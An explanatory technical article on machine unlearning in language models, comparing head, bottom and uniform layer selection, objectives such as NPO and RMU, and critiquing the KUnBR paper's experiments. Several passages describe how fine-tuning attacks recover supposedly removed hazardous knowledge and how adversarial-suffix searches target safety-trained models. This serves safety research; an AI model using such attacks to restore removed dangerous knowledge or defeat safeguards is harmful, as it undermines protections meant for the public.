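# Which transformer layers to change when making a language model forget

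## Language-model layers, targeted forgetting and the three choices of depth

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. For large language models, this usually involves further training. An engineer adjusts the model's weights until it can no longer reproduce a given set of examples, called the forget set. Its behaviour on a second set, the retain set, should stay the same. A language model is a stack of layers, so the engineer also has to decide whether to change the weights in layers near the output, layers near the input, or all layers alike. Researchers disagree about how much this decision matters, partly because they mean different things by "choosing a layer".

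### One question on its way through 32 layers

Llama 3 8B, a common test model in this field, has 32 layers. Given the prompt "The World Health Organization was founded in the year", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each one. This vector is the initial hidden state at that token's position. Each layer reads the hidden state, computes a correction and adds it to the hidden state. To answer correctly, the model must have a hidden state at the position of "year" that makes "1948" the most likely continuation after all 32 corrections.

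A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the state at "year" can take in what earlier layers worked out at "World Health Organization" and "founded". The feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these networks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and proposed reading them as a memory. Leaving out bias terms, the network computes

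$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where x is the incoming hidden state and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and its match with x gives a coefficient m_i. Each row of V is a value, a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to that coefficient. In the example, a key might respond to text about the founding of international bodies, and its value might push the state towards years in the middle of the twentieth century.

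Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the same word, while from layer 10 upwards topics such as television shows became more common. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into token scores and checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the word that followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% they give for a random guess.

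A layer's output combines many memories, so a fact should not be pictured as one row in one matrix. In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every single memory in it. The evidence also concerns predicting the next word in running text, which is less specific than recalling a fact such as a founding date. Later researchers have still kept the key-value picture. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, extend it to the Llama family, whose feed-forward networks have three matrices, two that together form the key and a third that maps it to a value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of what the network does. Lee, Hwang and colleagues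 (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, acknowledge as a limitation that they assume knowledge is stored in the feed-forward networks and leave out attention.

After layer 32, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the output of an earlier layer, such as layer 20, to see which token already scores highest there. This technique, called the logit lens, is close to what Geva and colleagues did with their value vectors. It has the weakness they acknowledged, which is that it relies on the assumption that early and late layers represent tokens in the same way. An answer that the logit lens does not reveal at layer 5 may still be present there in another form.

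### What counts as forgetting

Some of the demand for unlearning is legal. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and copyright suits such as the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Other researchers want to remove dangerous knowledge from models, for instance about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

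The clean solution would be to delete the forget set and train again from the beginning, which costs too much to do for every request. The retrained model nevertheless serves as the ideal. Ren and colleagues write p\* for its output distribution and define unlearning as the search, among the distributions that a method can reach, for the one closest to it:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

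Here D is any measure of distance between distributions. The definition covers utility as well as forgetting, because the retrained model still performs normally on everything outside the forget set.

This ideal refers only to outputs and doesn't specify which weights should change. A model that computes "1948" in its middle layers and suppresses it in the last one could match the ideal on every question a tester thinks of. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) therefore sets a stricter standard. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead. If a method has removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two histories. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. This standard seems more relevant to legal erasure. Ren and colleagues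 accept that suppressing the output may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, and they sort methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression.

### Four training objectives

Gradient ascent is the oldest of the common methods. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

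$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the current weights θ. This quantity has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that an example which the model has already forgotten goes on pulling at the weights with undiminished force. In their language-model runs, utility soon fell to zero and the output became gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Careful settings can hold it off. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, kept gradient ascent stable with low learning rates and early stopping, though they only wanted to make a model less certain about easy science questions and did not try to erase anything.

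Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In Deeb and Roger's notation,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary prediction losses, and α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. When α is zero, the method reduces to gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes the forgetting term itself. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

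$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, so forgotten examples gradually stop affecting the training. At common settings it shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, the value Lee, Huang and colleagues used in *MUSE* (2024), an answer whose probability has fallen to a millionth of its original value still has 40% of its initial weight. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

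These three objectives all start from the probabilities at the end of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a hidden state inside it. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h^{(\ell)}_{\theta}(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h^{(\ell)}_{\theta}(x) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{frozen}}(x)\right\|^2$$

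where h^(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed during training, and c is a scaling factor. The first term drives the hidden states of forget examples towards one meaningless point. The second keeps the hidden states of retain examples where they were in the original model. The layers above ℓ then receive an input from which they can no longer build the answer, and Dang and colleagues argue that the result is low confidence and wrong or nonsensical text. How well this works depends on the depth of ℓ.

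### The benchmarks and their scores

Three benchmarks recur in this literature.

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers first teach the facts to a model and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.
- WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, uses four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge that a model picked up in its original training.
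- MUSE tests the forgetting of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books against six criteria, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and performance over repeated deletion requests.

TOFU's advantage is that researchers can compare an unlearned model with the ideal, a model trained without the forget set. This is possible because the writers described in the dataset are fictional. "Forget quality" measures how statistically close the two models are. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. TOFU's weakness is that models learn its facts in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, so tests on them can make a method look more effective than it is.

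Nobody has a model that never saw WMDP's hazardous material to compare against, so researchers report forget accuracy, the share of questions about the forgotten material that the model still answers correctly. The target is 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four choices. A score well below 25% is no better, because a model can systematically avoid the right answer only if it still contains information that identifies that answer. Researchers measure utility separately, often by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They still use WMDP as a benchmark and RMU as a baseline, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

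### Head, bottom and uniform selection

The names of the three choices come from Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), who compared all three directly in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They first divide the model into groups of adjacent layers. With 32 layers and eight groups, the first group is layers 1 to 4 and the last is layers 29 to 32. Head selection takes the groups closest to the output, and bottom selection takes those closest to the input. Uniform selection, which Guo and colleagues call "average", treats every group alike. "Uniform" can describe either training all layers together in a single run or working through the groups one at a time, since neither procedure favors a particular depth.

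Readers who go to the original papers will find the vocabulary unreliable:

| Word | Meanings in use |
|---|---|
| Head | The layers near the output; also one of the parallel units inside attention, or the matrix that produces the token scores. Guo and colleagues use "head layers" both for one of their three choices and for the last two layers, which their own method leaves out. |
| Top | Near the output; also highest in a ranking, as in Guo and colleagues' "top-K" groups, which can lie at any depth. |
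| Deep | Near the output, as in Dang and colleagues; also thorough, as when Guo and colleagues write of "deeper unlearning". |
| Shallow | Near the input, as in Geva and colleagues, who also use it for superficial text patterns; elsewhere, a change that affects only the model's outward behaviour. |
| Block | A single transformer layer in most papers; a group of layers in Guo and colleagues. |

Only experiments can show whether editing layers near the output produces more thorough forgetting. The double meaning of "deep" causes the most trouble here, because the word can mean both "near the output" and "thorough", which makes it sound as if one must lead to the other.

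### Where the loss sits, which weights move and where the knowledge lies

In a sentence such as "we unlearned at layer 7", layer 7 may be the loss layer, whose output is used to compute the forgetting objective, or an updated layer, whose weights training is allowed to change. The sentence may also mean that layer 7 is a storage layer, whose weights hold the knowledge to be forgotten, to the extent that this knowledge has a location.

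The first two are linked by the way neural networks learn. Consider a model with only four layers:

input → layer 1 → layer 2 → layer 3 → layer 4 → token scores

Suppose that the entire objective, for forget and retain examples alike, is computed on the output of layer 3. Training asks of every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The weights of layer 3 affect its output directly. Those of layers 1 and 2 affect it through the states they pass upwards. The weights of layer 4 come into play only after the loss has been computed, so their gradient is exactly zero and they stay as they were. In symbols, with h₃ for the output of layer 3 and θ_k for the weights of layer k,

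$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_3}\,\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_3}{\partial \theta_4} = 0$$

The behaviour of layer 4 can still change, because it now receives a different input. If the retain term used the final token scores instead, layer 4 would get gradients from that term and its weights could change.

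Only layers up to and including the loss layer can therefore be updated, and the engineer can freeze any of these. RMU with ℓ = 7, for example, cannot be a head selection in a 32-layer model. Li and colleagues, in a version of the WMDP paper that still calls their method CUT, found it sufficient to compute the loss on layer ℓ and update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. Fang and colleagues similarly compute the loss on the last of their selected layers and change one feed-forward matrix in each. Moving ℓ from 7 to 20 under Li and colleagues' scheme changes both where the loss is computed and which weights are updated, so a difference in results could come from either. With gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, the loss is computed at the output and every layer receives a gradient, so the engineer has to freeze layers to get a head or bottom selection.

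Neither setting shows where the knowledge is stored. If the founding date of the World Health Organization is stored in the feed-forward weights of layers 8 to 12, and an engineer uses gradient ascent to update only layers 29 to 32, training can succeed by making the last layers suppress "1948" while layers 8 to 12 go on producing it. Guo and colleagues call layers that mask knowledge in this way cover layers. Conversely, an update far from the storage layers might disrupt the retrieval of a fact so badly that its location hardly matters. Lee and colleagues designed their localization study to separate these questions by confining new facts to a known set of value vectors before trying to unlearn them.

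### Three senses of "stable"

Researchers also praise methods for being stable, but they use the word in at least three ways. Zhang and colleagues mostly mean that the scores change smoothly from step to step during training and the model does not collapse. Guo and colleagues also mean behavior during training when they criticize the "instability" of uniform selection, because forget accuracy falls unevenly and levels off in the last rounds.

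Elsewhere, stability means preserved utility, so that a model that has lost the forget set still reasons, writes and recalls other facts about as well as before. A model may pass this test after one deletion but fail it after several, so MUSE tracks performance over successive requests. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that existing methods could not sustain performance across them.

The third sense is forgetting that lasts when someone tries to undo it. The standard check is Deeb and Roger's retraining test. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them at random into two parts, T and V. The developer trains the model to forget both. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on T alone, and the examiner measures accuracy on V. In their main experiments T had 628 questions and V had 157. Since T cannot teach the model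 the answers in V, a recovery in accuracy on V means the information must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding it. If accuracy does not recover, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better attack might have worked.

Deeb and Roger's results differ sharply between the second and third senses of stability. They considered only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, which makes the models stable by the utility standard. For facts from the original training, retraining on T still recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on V, whichever unlearning method they used.

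Recovery figures from different papers are not directly comparable because they are calculated differently. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Guo and colleagues subtract the accuracy before retraining from the accuracy after it, so a method that removes little knowledge can get a low recovery figure. In one of their runs, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU questions from 54.7% to just 47.8%, and retraining raised it to 54.8%. Their calculation gives a recovery of only 7 points, although the model regained all the accuracy it had lost.

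## The experiment that compared head, bottom and uniform selection

Guo and colleagues compared the three choices while testing their own unlearning method, in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The comparison takes up one figure and two paragraphs. Head selection hardly lowered forget accuracy, and bottom selection lowered it slightly. Uniform selection did somewhat better, but accuracy fell unsteadily and the decline slowed in the last rounds of training. A fourth option, which picks groups of layers by the size of their gradients, did best.

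All four runs first changed every layer of the model and then gave selected groups of layers extra training. "Head selection" in this experiment therefore means that the groups near the output got the extra training, though the other layers changed too.

### The cover-layer hypothesis

Guo and colleagues attribute the recoveries in the retraining test to cover layers. They suppose that ordinary unlearning changes these few layers a lot and barely changes the layers that produce the answer. The idea draws on *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which traced most of the forgetting effect to the feed-forward networks of the final layers.

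Guo and colleagues call the second part of the hypothesis gradient obstruction. Suppose that layer 10 helps to produce "1948" as the founding date of the World Health Organization, and that layers 29 to 32 have learned to suppress it. The gradient for layer 10 has to pass down through all the layers above. If the top layers no longer respond to the signal for "1948", weakening that signal slightly in layer 10 barely changes the output. Layer 10 then gets a very small gradient and stops changing, although it still contributes to the answer.

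This is plausible, but Guo and colleagues report no measurements of the gradients before and after a cover forms. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, the gradient from the forget loss does not shrink at the output, so any weakening would have to happen as it passes down through the layers.

### How the method works

Guo and colleagues call their method KUnBR, short for "Knowledge Density-Guided Unlearning via Blocks Reinsertion". It begins with a warm-up that applies ordinary gradient difference to all the weights, with the loss computed at the model's output. After the warm-up, the model has partly forgotten the material and, if the hypothesis is right, has developed a cover.

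Next comes a score for each layer, the "knowledge density". For every question x and answer y in the forget set, the researchers compute the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the layer's weights θ_l. They add up the absolute values of all its entries (the L1 norm) and average over the forget set:

$$K_l = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget}}\left[\left\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\right\|_1\right], \qquad K_l^{\text{norm}} = \frac{K_l}{\sum_{i=1}^{H} K_i}$$

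H is the number of layers. The norm is taken before the average, so two examples that pull a weight in opposite directions both add to the score instead of cancelling out. The second formula turns the scores into shares, so four layers with raw scores of 2, 3, 1 and 4 would have shares of 20%, 30%, 10% and 40%. No weights change at this stage. The score uses only the forget set, while some other methods also use gradients on the retain set.

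The researchers then add up the shares within each group of adjacent layers and rank the groups. By default, they divide the layers into eight groups (four layers each in a 32-layer model) and select six.

Guo and colleagues exclude any group that contains either of the last two layers, which at the default setting means layers 29 to 32. The scores rise steeply in the last two layers, and Guo and colleagues suspect that this is because these layers are so closely involved in producing the output, not because they hold more of the knowledge. They also report, without figures, that training only these two layers gave poor unlearning. The exclusion seems sensible, but it raises a doubt about the rest of the ranking, because a large gradient could also be misleading in earlier layers, such as layer 20.

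The last stage is re-insertion. Suppose the selection includes the third group, layers 9 to 12. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the original model, which still answers "1948", and replace its layers 9 to 12 with the corresponding layers of the warmed-up model.
2. Freeze all the other layers and train this "grafted" model with gradient difference. The loss is again at the output. Its gradients pass through the frozen layers 13 to 32 without changing them, and only layers 9 to 12 move.
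3. Put the newly trained layers 9 to 12 back into the warmed-up model.
4. Do the same for the next selected group.

The frozen layers come from the original model, so they contain no cover and cannot develop one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the forgetting has to happen in the re-inserted group.

Even so, the group may not lose the knowledge. Layer 12 could learn to suppress what layers 9 to 11 produce, which would hide the knowledge within the group instead of removing it. The group could also disturb the hidden state so much that layers 13 to 16 fail to recall a fact they still store. Guo and colleagues reply to the first possibility that a group is better understood as a memory unit than as a small language model, and that the method resists retraining even when every group is a single layer. Their single-layer results, given below, only partly support this.

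The finished model also combines parts that were never trained together in their final form. Each selected group was trained to break the answer while the layers around it were intact. Layers 29 to 32 keep any changes the warm-up made to them, including any that cover up the answer.

### The three-way result

Guo and colleagues replaced the density ranking with head, bottom or uniform selection and kept the rest of the method the same. The figure plots forget accuracy over eight epochs (passes through the training data), with one curve for each variant and one for KUnBR. The accuracy axis runs from 30% to 60%.

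To explain the head result, they say that unless the middle and lower layers also change, changing the top layers does little, "possibly because these layers do not actually serve as the primary storage" of the knowledge. They describe the bottom variant's effect as limited but don't explain it separately. They say the density ranking's success confirms that the score measures how much of the unwanted knowledge each layer holds.

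The head result is hard to reconcile with the cover-layer hypothesis. If a few layers near the output can hide an answer, training those layers should lower forget accuracy quickly, and the weakness should appear only when someone retrains the model. Re-insertion seems to favor this outcome because it places the head group on top of an intact, frozen model, where suppressing the answer is the easiest way to raise the forget loss. Yet forget accuracy hardly changed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that other researchers have achieved unlearning by training only the last few feed-forward networks.

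One possible reason is KUnBR's very low learning rate, 0.00000015. A run that changes fewer weights at the same rate will usually make slower progress, so if the head variant covered fewer layers than KUnBR, it may have needed a higher rate or more epochs. The researchers don't report tuning the rate separately for each variant.

### How well the full method works

The evidence for KUnBR as a whole is much fuller than the evidence for the three-way comparison. Guo and colleagues took over the retraining test from Deeb and Roger, along with their four datasets:

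- Years asks when events of the twentieth century happened.
- MMLU serves here as material to forget. Deeb and Roger sorted its subjects into ten categories with little overlap, five for forgetting and five for the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped is a version of WMDP without questions that depend on the same facts. It has 785 questions. Guo and colleagues give the number as 3,668, which is the size of the full benchmark.
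- Random Birthdays consists of invented names with random birth years, which the model has to learn in an extra round of training before it can forget them.

The table below gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The first number in each cell is accuracy after unlearning, and the second is accuracy after the retraining test. "Random incorrect answer" is a baseline that trains the model on texts stating the wrong options.

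| Method | MMLU | Years | WMDP-Deduped | Random Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 99.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2 / 59.2 | 25.9 / 50.6 | 29.2 / 66.8 | 23.5 / 87.2 |
| Gradient difference | 35.0 / 57.6 | 25.9 / 68.3 | 30.5 / 62.4 | 64.9 / 80.2 |
| RMU | 24.8 / 49.0 | 24.2 / 68.3 | 29.9 / 64.9 | 36.3 / 88.5 |
| Random incorrect answer | 26.7 / 48.4 | 18.3 / 65.8 | 26.2 / 52.2 | 61.7 / 73.8 |
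| NPO | 31.2 / 38.8 | 26.5 / 67.7 | 35.6 / 58.4 | 71.3 / 78.3 |
| KUnBR without warm-up | 36.3 / 40.7 | 25.9 / 36.7 | 29.9 / 56.6 | 46.4 / 54.1 |
| KUnBR | 16.5 / 28.0 | 25.9 / 36.0 | 29.2 / 38.8 | 36.9 / 43.9 |

After retraining, KUnBR has the lowest accuracy on all four datasets. Most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The Random Birthdays figures correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 157, the size of one of Deeb and Roger's test splits. With that many questions, the margin of error on a single figure is at most about 8 percentage points. Deeb and Roger reduced theirs to 5.5 points by averaging two runs. On Zephyr-7B, KUnBR's accuracy after retraining is the lowest on three of the datasets, at 42.7% on WMDP-Deduped, 28.5% on Years and 34.4% on MMLU. On Random Birthdays, plain gradient difference is slightly lower, at 46.5% against KUnBR's 47.1%.

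KUnBR without re-insertion is plain gradient difference, so comparing the two shows what re-insertion adds. On Random Birthdays, accuracy before retraining is 64.9% without re-insertion and 36.9% with it. After retraining, it is 80.2% without and 43.9% with. On Years, both methods reach 25.9% before retraining, and re-insertion helps only afterwards, when accuracy rises to 68.3% for gradient difference and 36.0% for KUnBR.

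Leaving out the warm-up makes no real difference on Years, but on WMDP-Deduped it raises accuracy after retraining from 38.8% to 56.6%, close to the 62.4% for plain gradient difference. On that dataset, training one group of layers at a time does not seem to be enough without an earlier run over all the layers.

The ablation has a flaw, however, because it apparently changed the weight on protecting the retain set as well as removing re-insertion. The run "without re-insertion" has the same figures as the gradient difference baseline, which suggests that they are the same run. Guo and colleagues list a retain coefficient of 1 for gradient difference and 0.1 for KUnBR. For facts from the original training, the difference in weight probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Deeb and Roger found that such facts often came back even without any retain loss.

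The Random Birthdays comparison is weaker. After plain gradient difference, the model still got 64.9% of the answers right, so it had barely unlearned them. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model still gives the correct birth year of an invented person, Julia Brown, after this treatment. Deeb and Roger tuned the strength of each method separately and found a recovery rate below 35% for gradient difference on the same dataset. Since the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, that implies an accuracy of about 35% or less after retraining, which is better than KUnBR's 43.9%. The dataset may explain part of the discrepancy. An early version gave some names two different birthdays, and retraining on that version brought the facts back. Guo and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

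KUnBR did not remove everything either. Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%, almost 13 points below KUnBR's result. On MMLU, the 16.5% after unlearning is too far below chance to be easily explained by luck, so the model was probably avoiding right answers that it could still identify. After retraining, it scored 28.0%, which is close to chance.

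KUnBR's utility looks good, with some reservations. Guo and colleagues measured reasoning, factual knowledge, truthfulness and fluency after unlearning each of the four datasets, giving 16 scores per method. KUnBR's reasoning score stayed between 40.1 and 41.2, while NPO and random incorrect answer fell below 6 on three of the four datasets. KUnBR came first in three of the 16 scores, although Guo and colleagues write that it was best in most of the tests. They don't give scores for the original model, so we can't tell how much damage unlearning did. KUnBR's four scores for Years are identical to RMU's, which looks like a copying error in one of the two rows.

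A smaller test used prompts meant to draw out the forgotten WMDP material, for instance by adding a prefix to the question. Accuracy rose from 18.18% to 21.21% with gradient difference and stayed at 18.18% with KUnBR. These percentages are consistent with six and seven correct answers out of 33, so the difference may be a single question.

### What the three curves leave open

Guo and colleagues report only forget accuracy for the head, bottom and uniform variants, with no utility scores or retraining results. They argue that low forget accuracy can be superficial, and the Years column supports this. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KUnBR all reach 25.9% there, so they look equally good until retraining raises them to 50.6%, 68.3% and 36.0%. The head, bottom and uniform variants could differ just as much in how well their forgetting lasts, and their ranking could differ from the one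 the forget accuracy curves show.

Guo and colleagues also don't name the dataset or model the figure refers to. They don't state how many groups each variant re-inserted, and that number matters a great deal.

If every variant used six of the eight groups, as KUnBR does by default, bottom selection would cover groups 1 to 6. KUnBR picks six groups from the first seven, so it would share at least five of them with bottom selection. A large gap between their curves would have to come from a single group of four layers. Head selection would cover groups 3 to 8 (layers 9 to 32), which is most of the model.

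If the variants instead used fewer groups, say two each, their names would fit better. Head selection would mean layers 25 to 32, and bottom selection would mean layers 1 to 8. But KUnBR would then have re-inserted three times as many layers as either variant, so its lead could come from the number of layers as easily as from their position. The experiment therefore isn't a clean test of depth under either reading.

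The default setting also makes KUnBR itself nearly uniform. Uniform selection covers all eight groups of layers, and KUnBR gives the extra training to six of them. It excludes the last group and uses the density score only to choose which one of the other seven (layers 1 to 28) to leave out. KUnBR's advantage over the uniform curve may come mostly from sparing the last four layers, which Guo and colleagues excluded because they didn't trust the density score there.

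A simple check would have been to do seven runs, each leaving out a different group, to see whether the choice of group matters. Guo and colleagues do not report such runs or a random selection, and they don't list which groups the score picked. Their claim that the comparison confirms the score's accuracy goes well beyond the evidence.

The order in which the uniform variant trained the groups might also explain why its curve slowed. With eight groups and eight epochs, it could have trained one group per epoch, starting from the input. Its last epochs would then have trained the groups near the output, which had little effect in the head variant as well. Guo and colleagues don't describe the order, so this is only a guess.

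### Changing the number and size of the groups

Guo and colleagues ran a further experiment that gives more evidence about selection than the three curves do. Using the Years dataset, they varied the number of groups and the share of groups that KUnBR re-inserts, and this time they ran the retraining test. They don't name the model. If it has 32 layers, re-inserting 25% of the groups always means eight layers, 50% means 16 and 75% means 24, whatever the group size. The cells again give accuracy after unlearning and after retraining.

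| Groups | Layers per group | 8 layers selected | 16 layers selected | 24 layers selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24.1 / 25.9 | 23.4 / 45.6 | 23.4 / 25.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 23.4 / 44.9 | 20.9 / 30.4 | 24.1 / 31.6 |
| 16 | 2 | 25.0 / 24.7 | 30.4 / 50.0 | 38.6 / 15.2 |
| 32 | 1 | 25.0 / 23.4 | 34.8 / 50.0 | 53.8 / 29.1 |

The table doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that using only four groups hampers forgetting and weakens resistance to retraining, because each group spans too many layers. With four groups, two of the three settings end at 25.9% after retraining, which is lower than any result with eight groups.

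One of those settings, a share of 75%, is in effect a uniform selection. The last of the four groups, layers 25 to 32, is excluded, so this share takes all three remaining groups whatever their density scores. The result was 23.4% after unlearning and 25.9% after retraining, slightly better than the 24.1% and 31.6% of the default setting, which uses the score to select groups. The difference is small enough to be noise, but treating layers 1 to 24 alike worked at least as well here as ranking them. This evidence also includes the retraining test that the published uniform curve lacks.

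The effect of adding layers is erratic. For a given group size, the groups selected at 25% are also selected at 50%, assuming the ranking stays the same from run to run. If the score finds the layers that hold the knowledge, adding the next-best ones should lower accuracy after retraining or leave it unchanged. But going from eight layers to 16 raised it from 23.4% to 50.0% with single-layer groups and from 24.7% to 50.0% with two-layer groups. Perhaps groups trained separately to disrupt an answer interfere with one another when combined in one model, but no one has tested this.

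The two lowest cells on the right are also odd because retraining lowered the model's accuracy. In the run with 24 single layers, the model still answered 53.8% of the questions correctly after unlearning, so it had forgotten little, but only 29.1% after retraining. In the run with two-layer groups, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 15.2%. Guo and colleagues treat both as cases in which the attack recovered nothing, but an attacker could go back to the model from before retraining. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six epochs and kept the best result. With a low learning rate and a single epoch, a model at 53.8% should stay near that figure, so the retraining in these runs was probably less thorough than Deeb and Roger's or too aggressive. That also casts some doubt on the other low figures in the table.

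Even for the default setting, the scores in the table above differ from the main results. On Years, the main results are 25.9% and 36.0% for Llama 3 8B and 25.3% and 28.5% for Zephyr-7B, while the table has 24.1% and 31.6%. Variation of this size between runs would be normal with about 157 questions, so differences of four or five points in the table are weak evidence that one selection method works better than another.

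The result in the top left cell could be the most informative about depth. In that test, KUnBR re-inserted a single group of eight adjacent layers and did as well after retraining as when it re-inserted all 24 eligible layers. The group must have been layers 1 to 8, 9 to 16 or 17 to 24, but Guo and colleagues don't report which.

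## Experiments that apply the same forgetting loss at different depths

Guo and colleagues' comparison does not show whether the position of the updated layers matters or only their number. A more direct test applies the same method at different depths and measures the result at each one. Dang and colleagues did this with RMU on four models. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, did it with three unlearning methods and up to 12 languages. In both studies, forgetting mostly failed near the output, as it did with head selection in the three-way comparison. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, concluded instead that unlearning works best in later layers.

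The three groups did not move the same thing, and they worked with different kinds of knowledge:

| Study | What moves through the model | Updated layers | Material to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | RMU's loss layer ℓ | ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the original training |
| Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu | The updated layer; with RMU, the loss layer moves with it | One | Chemistry exam questions, taught in an extra round of training |
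| Tang and Khanna | The loss layer of an added term; the main loss stays at the output | Apparently all | TOFU's fictitious authors |

### Why RMU should work at any depth

According to Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, the WMDP researchers chose RMU's layer in 2024 by hyperparameter search. Such a search finds a setting that works but doesn't show why it works. The outcome also depends on c, the length of the random target vector, so a layer that fails with one value of c might succeed with another. Dang and colleagues use layer 7 and c = 6.5 as the baseline for Zephyr-7B, so training changes layers 5, 6 and 7.

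Their explanation of RMU starts from a model in which training has fully succeeded. Every token of a forget example then has the hidden state cu + ε after layer ℓ, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for the computation in all the layers above ℓ, J for the matrix of its derivatives at cu, and W for the unembedding matrix. The token scores are approximately

$$W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon$$

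The first term on the right is the same for every forget example, so the upper layers start from the same vector and produce the same scores, apart from some noise, whether the prompt is about a virus or malware. Dang and colleagues equate this randomness with low confidence.

The mathematics doesn't quite establish the last step, because the fixed term could strongly favor one token, and the model would then confidently give the same wrong answer to everything. Dang and colleagues therefore tested that step on Zephyr-7B. They had the model generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest token score at every step. After RMU at layer 7, these scores were lower and more tightly clustered than in the original model. This fits the argument, but a lower top score doesn't by itself prove lower confidence, because probabilities depend on the gaps between scores.

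The same reasoning may explain why RMU resists attacks that search for a string of characters to add to a harmful prompt. The best-known search follows the gradient of the output with respect to the prompt's tokens. If the hidden state at layer ℓ is nearly constant, changing a token barely affects the output, so the gradient is little help to the attacker. An attacker who can retrain the weights doesn't need that gradient, and RMU did poorly in the retraining tests described above.

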